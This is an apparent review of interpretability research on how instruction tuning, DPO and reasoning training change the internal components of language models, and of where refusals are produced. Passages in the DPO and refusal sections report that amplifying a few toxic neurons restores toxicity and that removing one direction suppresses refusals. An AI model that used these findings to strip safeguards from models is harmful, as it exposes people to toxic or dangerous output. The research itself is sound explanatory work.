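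A cut-off at 20 heads may exaggerate the separation, because the effect of instructions is spread over more heads. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the top heads for examples each raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the top heads for instructions. A head with such a small effect can easily fall just outside the top 20. Davidson and colleagues also found that the instruction heads contribute more on example prompts (0.4 points) than the example heads do on instruction prompts (0.3 points). Some instruction heads may therefore have a minor role in learning from examples.

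Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, which could mean they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from the larger size of the combined vector.

### Where a signal is active and where it is stored

Davidson and colleagues also took instruction vectors from tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B, this brought the base model's accuracy close to the tuned model's with the same vector. In the smaller Llama 3.2 models, it had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy. So three of the base models could use a good task vector, although they could not produce an equally good one from an instruction.

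The tuned model's task signal is active in the top 20 heads, but tuning may have stored the new ability elsewhere. To find out where, Sun and colleagues applied weight patching to instruction following in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. Other researchers have transplanted weights to study refusal.

Sun and colleagues gave the base and tuned models the same prompt and moved the tuned weights of one head or neuron at a time into the base model. To measure how much closer this brought the base model to following the instruction, they used an internal direction instead of the text:

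```
v    = average of [ x(with instruction) − x(without instruction) ]
F(M) = similarity between model M's residual-stream vector and v
```

Here x is the tuned model's residual-stream vector at one chosen position and layer. The average is over many pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the instruction. To choose the layer, Sun and colleagues added v to the base model at different layers and kept the one where this best restored compliance. For every task they studied, the best results came from the middle-to-late layers.

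The score of a component c is the share of the gap between the two models that its tuned weights close:

```
E(c) = [ F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base) ] / [ F(tuned) − F(base) ]
```

Suppose the similarity is 0.10 in the base model and 0.50 in the tuned model, and giving the base model one neuron's tuned weights raises its similarity to 0.14. The neuron then scores (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.1. Sun and colleagues average this score over prompts.

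Llama 2 13B has more than half a million neurons, and testing each one separately takes weeks. The shortcut is attribution patching applied to weights:

```
E(c) ≈ Σ (tuned weight − base weight) · ∂F/∂weight / [ F(tuned) − F(base) ]
```

The sum runs over the component's weights, and the gradient comes from the base model. A weight counts for a lot if tuning changed it substantially and F is sensitive to it. Sun and colleagues compared the shortcut with exact patching on three consumer graphics cards:

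| Model | Exact patching of all neurons | Shortcut | Shared among the top 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

For the top 20 heads, agreement was 66–68% in all three models. The shortcut is good enough to produce a shortlist, but in the larger models it misses about half of the neurons that exact patching ranks highest.

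Sun and colleagues used six instructions from IFEval: avoid commas, add a title, divide the answer into sections, wrap it in quotation marks, highlight a number of passages, and write only in capital letters. They left out the other IFEval tasks because the directions they extracted for those were too weak to use as a measure. Their results therefore apply to formatting rules that a single direction can largely enforce, and many instructions may not work that way.

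### Early neurons, middle heads and later neurons

Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with activation patching on the same prompts and measure. For activation patching, they copied a component's output, instead of its weights, from the tuned model into the base model. On the capital-letters task, the two methods picked out few of the same components. Activation patching mostly picked out heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching picked out neurons in the early layers.

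They proposed an account with three stages. Early neurons are the source of the signal that an instruction is in force, middle heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into text. Their main evidence comes from ablating groups of components and, separately, restoring them in the base model:

| Components | Effect of ablating them | Effect of restoring them in the base model |
|---|---|---|
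| Early neurons, from weight patching | Strong loss of compliance | Strong recovery |
| Middle heads, from activation patching | Sharp loss from removing a few heads | Limited recovery |
| Later heads | Some matter | Weak recovery |
| Later neurons | Rapid loss | Much larger recovery than for later heads |

The middle heads are therefore necessary but far from sufficient. This fits the idea that they route a signal from earlier neurons, because a tuned head in a base model has little to route if those neurons do not supply the signal. It also fits Davidson and colleagues' transfer experiment, in which they added the heads' finished outputs to the base models and so bypassed the need for that signal. Sun and colleagues also found that the important heads attend much more to the instruction's tokens than they do in the base model.

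Part of the ordering follows from the method, however. Sun and colleagues count a component as a possible source only if it comes before the layer where they measure F, since nothing later can affect F. They look for executors only after that layer, by measuring how close the base model's next-token probabilities come to the tuned model's, so executors had to come later than sources. The experiments could have contradicted the division of labour between heads and neurons, and the finding that the sources lie in the early layers rather than just before the measured one.

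Ablating a fairly small set of early neurons made compliance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the collapse. Ablating later neurons reduced compliance roughly in proportion to the number removed. Later neurons also promote tokens that relate more clearly to the required format. The threshold effect among early neurons is a problem for any method that scores neurons individually, including exact weight patching. If a neuron helps only when others are present, transplanting it alone into the base model may do almost nothing.

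Sun and colleagues also ranked neurons using only one of their weight vectors at a time. Using the gate vector or the other input vector gave much the same list as using all the weights, but using the output vector gave a noticeably different one. This suggests that tuning mostly changed what activates these neurons and had less effect on what they add once active.

To connect the first two stages, Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest and traced which earlier neurons supply them. They compared these suppliers with the neurons that weight patching had found directly. The table gives the share in common, averaged over the six tasks:

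| Model | Best-matching head | Average of the top 5 heads | Average of all 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

In the 3B model, the overlap for the best-matching head ranged from 0.41 for dividing text into sections to 0.78 for capital letters. Two random sets of 1,000 neurons in this model would share only about four. However, some agreement is built in, because the tracing score also multiplies the changes in a neuron's weights by gradients that lead to the same F. The ablation and restoration results are better evidence because they measure the model's behaviour.

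### Different neurons for different instructions

The division between neurons and heads recurred in all six tasks, but the top-ranked heads and neurons for different tasks overlapped little. Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons they had found for one task and tested the resulting model on all six. Compliance usually recovered most on the task that the neurons came from, with some recovery on the others. These results show no sign of a single set of neurons that makes a model follow formatting instructions in general.

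The sets are also large, as even 5% of the neurons in the 3B model is more than 11,000. When Sun and colleagues restored only the top 5% of heads and neurons, the base models regained a substantial part of the tuned models' compliance, and the components from weight patching consistently did better than those from activation patching. For this test they measured compliance with IFEval's own checks, so the result does not depend on the internal direction.

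Sun and colleagues then used the scores to merge models. Developers can combine several fine-tuned versions of one base model by averaging their weight changes. Sun and colleagues instead set each version's share of a component in proportion to the component's score in that version. They merged three versions of Llama 2 13B, tuned for instructions, mathematics and code, in four combinations, and compared their method with six others on six benchmarks. Their method had the highest average score in three combinations. In the fourth, code with mathematics, it scored 33.2 and the best rival scored 33.7.

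Their highest IFEval score, 54.0, came from merging a code model with an instruction model. Plain averaging scored 40.3, and the instruction model alone scored only 35.5. Since both merges beat the instruction model, merging must help in some way besides keeping that model's important components intact. The component scores are evidently useful for merging, but the benchmark results are only indirect evidence that these scores correctly locate instruction following. Shuffling the same scores among components before merging would be a more direct test.

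### A summary at the end of the instruction

Weight patching identifies components that help produce a signal for an instruction, but not when the model forms that signal. The model could summarise the instruction as soon as it reads it, or process the instruction's words again when it reaches the query. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities on the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2, with 1 and 7 billion weights.

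The experiments used pairs of tasks with the same query but different instructions. In one pair, the query is an adjective such as "big", and the instruction asks for either the comparative ("bigger") or the opposite ("small"). In another, the query is an animal, and the instruction asks either for its typical colour or whether it can fly. The experiments also used four tasks from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests. These tasks involve metaphors, implied answers, counting objects and sarcasm.

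The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the instruction and query together, and store the residual-stream vector at the instruction's last token, which is always a punctuation mark, at every layer.
2. Run the query again with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction.
3. Replace the filler's vector at one or two layers with the stored vectors, and measure how much the right answer rises.

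The model computes the stored vectors, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues call instruction vectors, before it reads the query, so the vectors cannot contain the query. If they help the model answer, it has already summarised something about the task by that point. The main measure is the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if the answer is the most probable token, 0.5 if it is second and 0.1 if it is tenth.

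The improvements clustered at certain layers, such as layers 3 and 7 of the 1B models when the question was whether an animal can fly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the last instruction token stores sufficient information about the instruction, but the gains they report are modest. In the 7B models, the best pair of layers raised the average reciprocal rank by at most 0.14 on any task, and by only 0.01 or 0.02 for animal colours. Moving an answer from far down the list to the top would raise its reciprocal rank by nearly 1. The token does store information about the instruction, but patching it at two layers is usually far from enough to replace the instruction.

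Bigoulaeva and colleagues also generated 200 rewordings of each instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the vectors. The probe was more than 98% accurate for every task in both base and tuned models. It may partly be detecting vocabulary, since rewordings of an instruction about animals will usually still mention animals. And because the probe also succeeds in base models, the presence of readable task information cannot account for the improvement from tuning.

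### Do two layers do more than the sum of each alone?

The central claim in *Patches of Nonlinearity* is that instruction vectors are superadditive. Patching two layers together helps at least as much as the sum of patching each alone:

```
f(layer i and layer j) ≥ f(layer i) + f(layer j)
```

Bigoulaeva and colleagues take this as evidence against the common assumption that each component has one causal role. If layer 3 matters only when layer 7 carries the matching signal, a researcher who tests layer 3 alone will find little effect and wrongly rule it out.

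The claim does not hold for all pairs. Bigoulaeva and colleagues published average effects for their strongest patches, and some of these allow a direct comparison:

| Model, task and measure | First layer alone | Second layer alone | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base, implied answers, logit | 0.93 (layer 0) | 0.98 (layer 1) | 1.02 |
| 1B SFT, counting objects, logit | 0.17 (layer 13) | 0.13 (layer 14) | 0.17 |
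| 1B SFT, sarcasm, logit | 0.19 (layer 13) | −0.05 (layer 14) | 0.21 |
| 7B DPO, can it fly, logit | 4.05 (layer 0) | 3.44 (layer 1) | 4.41 |
| 7B DPO, comparatives, reciprocal rank | 0.11 (layer 8) | 0.10 (layer 9) | 0.10 |

Only the sarcasm pair has a larger effect than the sum of its two layers' separate effects. In the other four pairs, the second layer adds little or nothing, probably because neighbouring layers hold almost the same vector. The layers in the pairs that Bigoulaeva and colleagues highlight are often further apart.

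They also report significance tests with extremely small p-values, but these tests do not support the claim. They scored each of 100 samples 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it did not. The published t-values match a test of whether the average score differs from 50, which any result would pass because the average must lie between 0 and 1. Converting the t-values back to counts shows that, for layers 3 and 7 on the flying task, the inequality held in 39 of 100 samples in the 1B SFT model and 50 of 100 in the DPO model. For layers 3 and 14 on the opposites task, it held in 88 of 100 in the SFT model. Ties count as successes, so these counts include any samples in which neither patch changed anything.

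The choice of measure can also create superadditivity. Suppose each patch raises the right answer's logit by 2, and both together raise it by 4. Either patch alone might move the answer from rank 50 to rank 10, while both move it to rank 1. The gain in reciprocal rank is then 0.08 for each patch but 0.98 for the two together, even though their effects on the logit are additive. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report raw logits, but they note that a patch can raise the logits of all tokens at once. Their paired tasks would let them avoid both problems by measuring the logit difference between "bigger" and "small".

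Some pairs of layers probably interact, since attention and MLP layers are nonlinear and general measures of interaction between components detect such effects elsewhere. The implications for circuits are narrower than Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest. Contrary to their argument, a causal graph can represent two variables that jointly determine a third, because a node can depend on its inputs in any way, including being active only if both inputs are active. Their argument does apply to searches that score components one at a time and add up the results. Sun and colleagues' early neurons, which matter as a group but hardly at all individually, are stronger evidence that such searches can mislead.

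### Do instruction vectors select later circuits?

To find out how the model uses the summary, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced routes from the last instruction token to the answer. For a given prompt, they recorded how strongly each MLP layer's neurons responded and how much the model rescaled each vector, and held those values constant. The model's output is then a sum over routes, each passing through particular heads from token to token. There are too many routes to list, so they followed each head only to the token it attends to most, and kept a route if its contribution alone placed the right answer among the top 100 tokens.

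The last instruction token usually started more of these routes than the other tokens. The main exception was the flying task, whose instruction has two sentences. The first asks whether the animal can fly, and the second asks for a yes-or-no answer. The full stop after the first sentence started more routes than the one at the end. Bigoulaeva and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a sign that the model summarises an instruction as soon as it is complete.

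They then compared the heads that the routes pass through. For three of the four paired tasks, the active heads were nearly identical in layers 0 and 1 and differed between tasks in later layers. The flying task fitted this pattern at its first full stop. They conclude that shared early heads build the instruction vector, which then selects a circuit for the task.

The evidence for selection is weak. Memory limits restricted the route analysis to the 1B models, and the pattern across tasks comes from comparing plots of head activity. The accompanying similarity scores measure whether the same heads remain active when the analysis follows each head to two tokens instead of one, not how head activity differs between tasks. For the comparative task in the SFT model, this similarity was 0.84 in layers 0 and 1 but 0.26 in layers 4 and 5. Differences between tasks in the later layers are therefore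 hard to interpret, because the patterns there depend heavily on how many tokens the analysis follows.

The method also involves no intervention, so it leaves open whether the routes differ because the instruction vector selects them or because the model attends again to other words of the instruction. A direct test would be to patch the vector for "state its antonym" into a run with the comparative instruction and check whether the later heads switch to the pattern for antonyms.

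### Where the two accounts agree

Both accounts hold that the model turns an instruction into an internal vector, which later components use to produce the answer. This claim has good support, since Sun and colleagues restored compliance by adding such a vector to a base model, and Davidson and colleagues did the same with a different method and different tasks. Both accounts also hold that which components use the vector depends on the task, but the evidence for this is better for Sun and colleagues' neurons than for the heads in OLMo 2.

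Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe processing in the early layers as nearly the same for every instruction, whereas Sun and colleagues found neurons in those layers that work best for one instruction. Both could be right, since the first result is about heads and the second about neurons. The same early heads might gather the words of any instruction, while different neurons respond depending on the task requested.

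The experiments cannot settle this because they have almost nothing in common. One set tests formatting rules that must hold for a whole reply, in Llama models, and the other tests one-word answers in OLMo 2. Applying weight patching to OLMo 2 on the paired adjective tasks would allow a comparison. The models needed are available, because the SFT version was fine-tuned directly from the base model.

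## Does instruction tuning build new components or reuse old ones?

Since tuning changes only the weights, a "new" component is an existing one that takes on a role it did not have in the base model. According to the reuse hypothesis, the components that perform a task before tuning still perform it afterwards, perhaps more strongly. According to the rival hypothesis, tuning recruits heads or neurons that did little or nothing for the task before. The two predict different results when researchers compare the models or exchange parts between them:

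| Experiment | If tuning reuses components | If tuning recruits new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Run only the base model's circuit inside the tuned model | It keeps most of the tuned model's performance | It loses most of the improvement |
| Copy tuned heads' outputs into the base model | This helps, because later components can read them | This helps little, unless the outputs already contain the answer |
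| Remove heads that appear only in the tuned model's circuit | Little changes | The tuned model loses the new ability, but the base model would not |

### The same circuit, but larger

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models keep track of objects. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". They used Llama-7B, a base model from 2023, and three models fine-tuned from it. Path patching in Llama-7B gave 90 heads, and 72 remained after they dropped those that contributed less than 1%. They then ran these 72 heads in all four models, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages:

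| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small add-on to the weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. Random circuits of the same size scored at most 0.01. In the arithmetic models, the old circuit alone did better than the whole base model, so part of the improvement happened inside that circuit.

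When Prakash and colleagues searched from scratch for circuits in the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the base model's original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so they describe fine-tuning as enhancing a mechanism. But the larger circuits are also evidence that fine-tuning recruited individual heads that weren't in the original circuit.

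The result for Vicuna is the closest to pure reuse, but conversation tuning barely changed Vicuna's accuracy on this task. The result shows that such tuning can preserve an existing ability, and provides little evidence about behaviours that the base model lacks. The test also kept every MLP layer intact, so it could not detect changes in those layers.

### Cross-model activation patching

To see which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues first identified what the heads do. One group reads the structure of the clause about Box F, a second computes that clause's position in the list, and a third carries the position to the last token. The final group uses the position to attend to "apple" and copies the word.

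They checked this by patching between prompts. For example, they copied the outputs of the position-carrying heads from a prompt with a question about the third box into a second prompt, which had different objects and a question about the first box. If the heads carry a position, the model should answer with the third object in the second prompt. It often did, in the base model and in all three tuned models.

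They then introduced cross-model activation patching, which keeps the prompt the same and changes the model. They ran the base model but replaced the chosen heads' outputs with those of the same heads in the tuned model. Sun and colleagues later did the same for instruction following.

Patching the final group of heads raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the arithmetic models. This is weak evidence for reuse, because these heads' outputs already contain the answer. Patching the heads that carry the position also raised accuracy substantially. This is better evidence, because the base model's own final heads had to use the tuned model's position signal, and they could do so even though fine-tuning might have changed how the model encodes positions. Davidson and colleagues' instruction vectors worked in some base models, which also suggests reuse.

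### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose a more radical version of the reuse hypothesis in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They argue that fine-tuning usually leaves an ability in place and adds a "wrapper", a small, local change that transforms the ability's output.

In their main experiment, they trained a small transformer to count letters in a string. In some versions, the letter to count was almost always a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b. In part or all of the fine-tuning data, b occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate (the size of each weight update), deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a and damaged its ability to count b. They could also still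 recover the number of a's from the model's internal vectors using linear probes.

This experiment makes a wrapper unusually likely to form, since adding one solves the task. Fine-tuning another of their models with a higher learning rate, on data without the shortcut, did change which letters the model attended to. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always produce a wrapper, and the data and learning rate affect whether it does.

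Jain and colleagues also tested small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. This table compares one such model with a control that had never seen twists in training:

| Steps of training on twists | Stories with a twist, after "deletion" | Stories with a twist, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
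| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models looked the same at first, but the one that had previously written twists learned to write them much faster than the other. Much of the ability had evidently survived the fine-tuning that seemed to remove it.

### More attention to instruction words

In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that attention heads in instruction-tuned models capture more relations between words and instruction verbs (such as "summarise"), mainly in the lower and middle layers. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that important heads attend more to the instruction after tuning. The 2024 version of Wu, Yao and colleagues' paper adds that the MLP layers "rotate" their pretrained knowledge towards users' tasks.

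Such a head is hard to classify as old or new, because it may have already linked verbs to their objects in the base model and, after tuning, do so more strongly when the verb is a command. Classifying it would require removing it from both the base and tuned models and comparing how much each model's performance drops.

There is also behavioural evidence for reuse. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that training a base model on answers alone, without the matching instructions, makes it follow instructions. The paper does not identify any components, but since the training data never paired an instruction with its answer, the base model must already have had some way of connecting them.

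### How does DPO reduce toxic output?

Preference training raises the opposite problem, because it often aims to remove a behaviour. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a base model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. Each training pair contained a harmless and a toxic continuation of a Wikipedia sentence.

The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promote insults or swear words. Subtracting just one of these vectors at the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

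DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including those of the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before DPO (1 means the same direction). The toxic neurons activated less, however. Lee and colleagues attribute this to an offset that many earlier neurons add to the residual stream, moving it away from the directions that activate the toxic neurons.

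Most of the neurons behind this offset are nominally inactive. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative value instead of zero. If DPO shifts such a neuron's output vector in one direction, the neuron pushes the residual stream a little in the opposite direction, and thousands of these pushes add up.

If the toxic neurons are intact and merely bypassed, they should be easy to reactivate. Lee and colleagues multiplied the input vectors of only seven toxic neurons by ten, and toxicity returned to 0.458, about its level before DPO.

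This experiment shows that seven amplified neurons are sufficient to make the model toxic again. It leaves open whether DPO worked by silencing them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this directly in four models, with Lee as a co-author. They took each model before DPO and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If silencing these neurons were the main mechanism, this would reproduce most of DPO's effect:

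| | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

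(The GPT-2 scores differ from Lee and colleagues' because the two papers used different toxicity classifiers.)

DPO moves the contributions of slightly more than half of all MLP neurons away from the toxic direction. Yang and colleagues sort these neurons into four groups, based on whether their output vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Among these neurons, DPO lowers the activations of those that point towards toxicity and raises the activations of those that point away from it.

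The shares can exceed 100% because Yang and colleagues selected only the neurons that DPO had moved in the helpful direction and left out the other half, which partly cancels the effect. The result shows that small shifts across the MLP layers are sufficient to produce the effect, but it is weak evidence that the four groups are real functional units.

A better test uses the model before DPO. Yang and colleagues changed activations by 1% in 55% of its neurons, with the sign of each change depending on the direction of the neuron's output vector. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, bringing it to 0.241 in Llama and 0.125 in Mistral. It also made continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlap less with the originals. In Llama, the overlap score fell from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO lowered it only to 0.221.

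Both papers support the claim that DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place and makes tiny changes almost everywhere. The later figures refute the narrower claim that DPO works mainly by silencing those neurons, most clearly in Llama and Gemma. They do not show which weights cause the shifts in activation, because a change in an earlier head can also change a neuron's activation.

These widespread changes look very different from Jain and colleagues' local wrapper. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the difference comes from DPO's penalty for moving away from the original model, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Both toxicity papers also applied DPO directly to base models, without the SFT stage that normally comes first when training a chat assistant.

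### New heads in reasoning models?

The main evidence for new components comes from models trained to write long chains of reasoning. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared three ways of training them, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the starting point:

- Distillation trains a small model on solutions written by a larger one. They used a published model that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model.
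- For SFT, they trained the starting model themselves on a public set of worked solutions. This is close to distillation.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of RL that scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same problem (16 here).

They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for competition mathematics in each model and called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's, which had 56 heads:

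| Training | Emergent heads | Where and when they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 32 | Mostly early to middle layers |
| SFT | 34 | Mostly middle to late layers, about half within 100 steps, and most remain |
| GRPO, two datasets | 19 and 20 | Few at a time, and they come and go as the reward rises and falls |

The distilled model's circuit kept about two-thirds of the heads and all the MLP layers from the starting model's circuit, so even here, training mostly extended an existing circuit.

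The contrast between SFT and GRPO is less general than the table suggests. In Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO also activated many heads after 500 steps, and Park and colleagues describe the pattern as closer to SFT. Their main GRPO run in Qwen also used one-fortieth of the SFT learning rate. This may account for part of the difference, since the learning rate mattered a lot in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

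The emergent heads may not be new. Each model's circuit comes from prompts that contain that model's own style of answer, so a head may appear only in the trained model's circuit because only that model was given a long chain of reasoning. Running the starting model on the same text would be a simple control.

The distillation comparison may also use the wrong starting model. Park and colleagues list the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math as their starting model, but *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) treats the distilled model as trained from the base version. If that is right, the instruction-tuned and distilled models were trained separately from the same base, and some "emergent" heads could be ones that instruction tuning had made less important.

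Removing the heads gives mixed results. These are scores of the distilled models on two mathematics competitions after Park and colleagues set 5 to 10 heads to zero:

| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the starting model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |

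AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem. On AMC, removing the heads that had supposedly dropped out of the smaller model's circuit hurt its score more than removing the emergent heads. Removing either group improved the larger model's score on AIME.

Removing about ten of the SFT heads reduced scores on three benchmarks almost to zero. But the comparison scores are from the starting model, so Park and colleagues seem to have removed the heads from that model. If so, the heads were already essential before SFT, which contradicts the idea that SFT created their role.

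They also examined Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without an explicit reasoning phase. They found no heads that were active only when reasoning was on, but many that were active only when it was off. In this model at least, long reasoning does not seem to depend on a dedicated set of heads.

### Changes in the weights themselves

He and Cao avoid the choice of prompts by comparing weight matrices directly. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix W into input directions V, output directions U and a strength for each pair of directions, listed in Σ. After instruction tuning or distillation, they found approximately this:

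```
W_base  = U · Σ · Vᵀ
W_tuned ≈ (U·Q) · (α·Σ) · (V·Q)ᵀ
```

He and Cao found that post-training changes all the main strengths by nearly the same factor α and turns the input and output directions by nearly the same rotation Q. They found no such common factor between two base models with different pretraining data. They conclude that post-training reorients structures from pretraining rather than building new ones.

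The common factor is good evidence that post-training preserves the overall structure of the matrices. The shared rotation is weaker evidence, because most small changes to a matrix would produce one. Such a change easily mixes directions with similar strengths, and does so in almost the same way on the input and output sides. Small changes can also have large effects on behaviour, as the DPO results show.

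In every distilled reasoning model that He and Cao studied, the attention output matrices grew by a larger factor than the other matrices. The output matrices determine what heads add to the residual stream, so distillation may strengthen heads' contributions in general. Some emergent heads could therefore have passed the threshold for inclusion in a circuit without doing anything new. However, He and Cao analyse whole matrices, and all the heads in a layer share one output matrix, so they cannot tell whether a few heads changed their roles. They also did not study RL.

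### What holds for which kind of training

For SFT on conversations and instructions, the evidence favours reuse, but tuning can still make important changes. Sun and colleagues restored compliance by transplanting tuned neurons, and their results suggest that tuning mainly changed what activates those neurons. The extent of reuse also varies by behaviour. Heads that follow a user's cue already exist in base models, while the MLP layers' contribution to refusal grows during tuning.

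The evidence on DPO, which covers only toxicity, suggests that it makes many small changes to existing neurons rather than adding a few new components or a local wrapper.

The best evidence for recruitment comes from Prakash and colleagues' study of models with specialised training on mathematics, rather than from the reasoning models. They compared these models with their parent model on the same kind of prompts and found that the circuit grew from 72 to 175 heads.

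The effect of RL on components is still unclear. Davidson and colleagues found that the final RL stage of OLMo 2 changed instruction vectors little, whereas Park and colleagues' results for GRPO differ between Qwen and Llama. Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared only the stages before RL. Tracing one circuit from the base model through SFT, DPO and RL, with identical text at each stage, would separate changes in the components from changes in the input.

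## Which components produce a refusal?

To refuse a harmful request, a model must first distinguish it from a harmless one and then score words that decline, such as "I can't", above words that begin an answer. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal in each model they studied. Removing it suppresses refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Harmfulness has a separate direction, and *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and that five model families share this structure. Different components could therefore carry out the two steps.

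### Measuring recognition and writing

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured both steps in 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion weights. They treated each layer's attention heads as one unit and its MLP as another.

To measure recognition, they trained a linear probe on each unit's output to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one (guessing would score 0.5). They also probed the residual stream just before and after each unit added its output, to see whether that output made the two groups easier to separate.

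To measure writing, they applied the logit lens to the residual stream and compared a list of refusal words with a list of compliance words:

```
R(x)              = log Σ exp(scores of refusal words) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance words)
writing           = R(x after the unit's contribution) − R(x before it)
selective writing = average writing on harmful requests − average writing on harmless ones
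```

Suppose an MLP layer raises R from 3 to 5 on harmful requests and from 1 to 1.5 on harmless ones. Its selective writing is the difference between the two increases, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A layer that raised R equally on all requests would score zero, because it would make the model more likely to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike.

In all 36 models, probes did better on average with the attention heads' outputs than with the MLP layers' outputs, especially in early layers. The early heads also made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate in the residual stream, while the MLP layers made almost no difference. The architecture explains much of this, because Weng and colleagues measured at the end of the prompt, and only attention heads can bring in information from earlier words.

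The result for writing is built in to a lesser extent. In all 18 tuned models, the MLP layers together did more selective writing than the heads. This fits the design of MLP neurons, whose fixed output vectors can promote particular words. The choice of words matters somewhat. Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison in three models with four word lists, and the MLP layers led in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was Qwen3-8B with one of the lists drawn from the model's own replies, where the heads scored 7.7 and the MLP layers 7.2.

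### What post-training adds

Post-training did not systematically improve the probes, so the base models already separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as the tuned models. Writing changed much more:

| | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity of MLP writing | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Specificity of the heads' writing | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| MLP writing against refusal, relative to writing for it | 0.78 | 0.32 |
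| Heads' writing against refusal, relative to writing for it | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Share of MLP writing for refusal in the last quarter of layers | 23% | 64% |

Specificity measures how strongly a component promotes refusal words relative to 16 matched lists of unrelated words. A value of 1 means it promotes both equally. The MLP layers in the base models therefore promoted refusal words barely more than unrelated words, but after post-training they promoted them much more.

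Post-training seems to reuse most of the model's existing recognition but add most of the writing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining directions in the residual stream. The direction that determines refusal in tuned models has only a weak precursor before post-training, with a cosine similarity of 0.155, about twice the level expected by chance.

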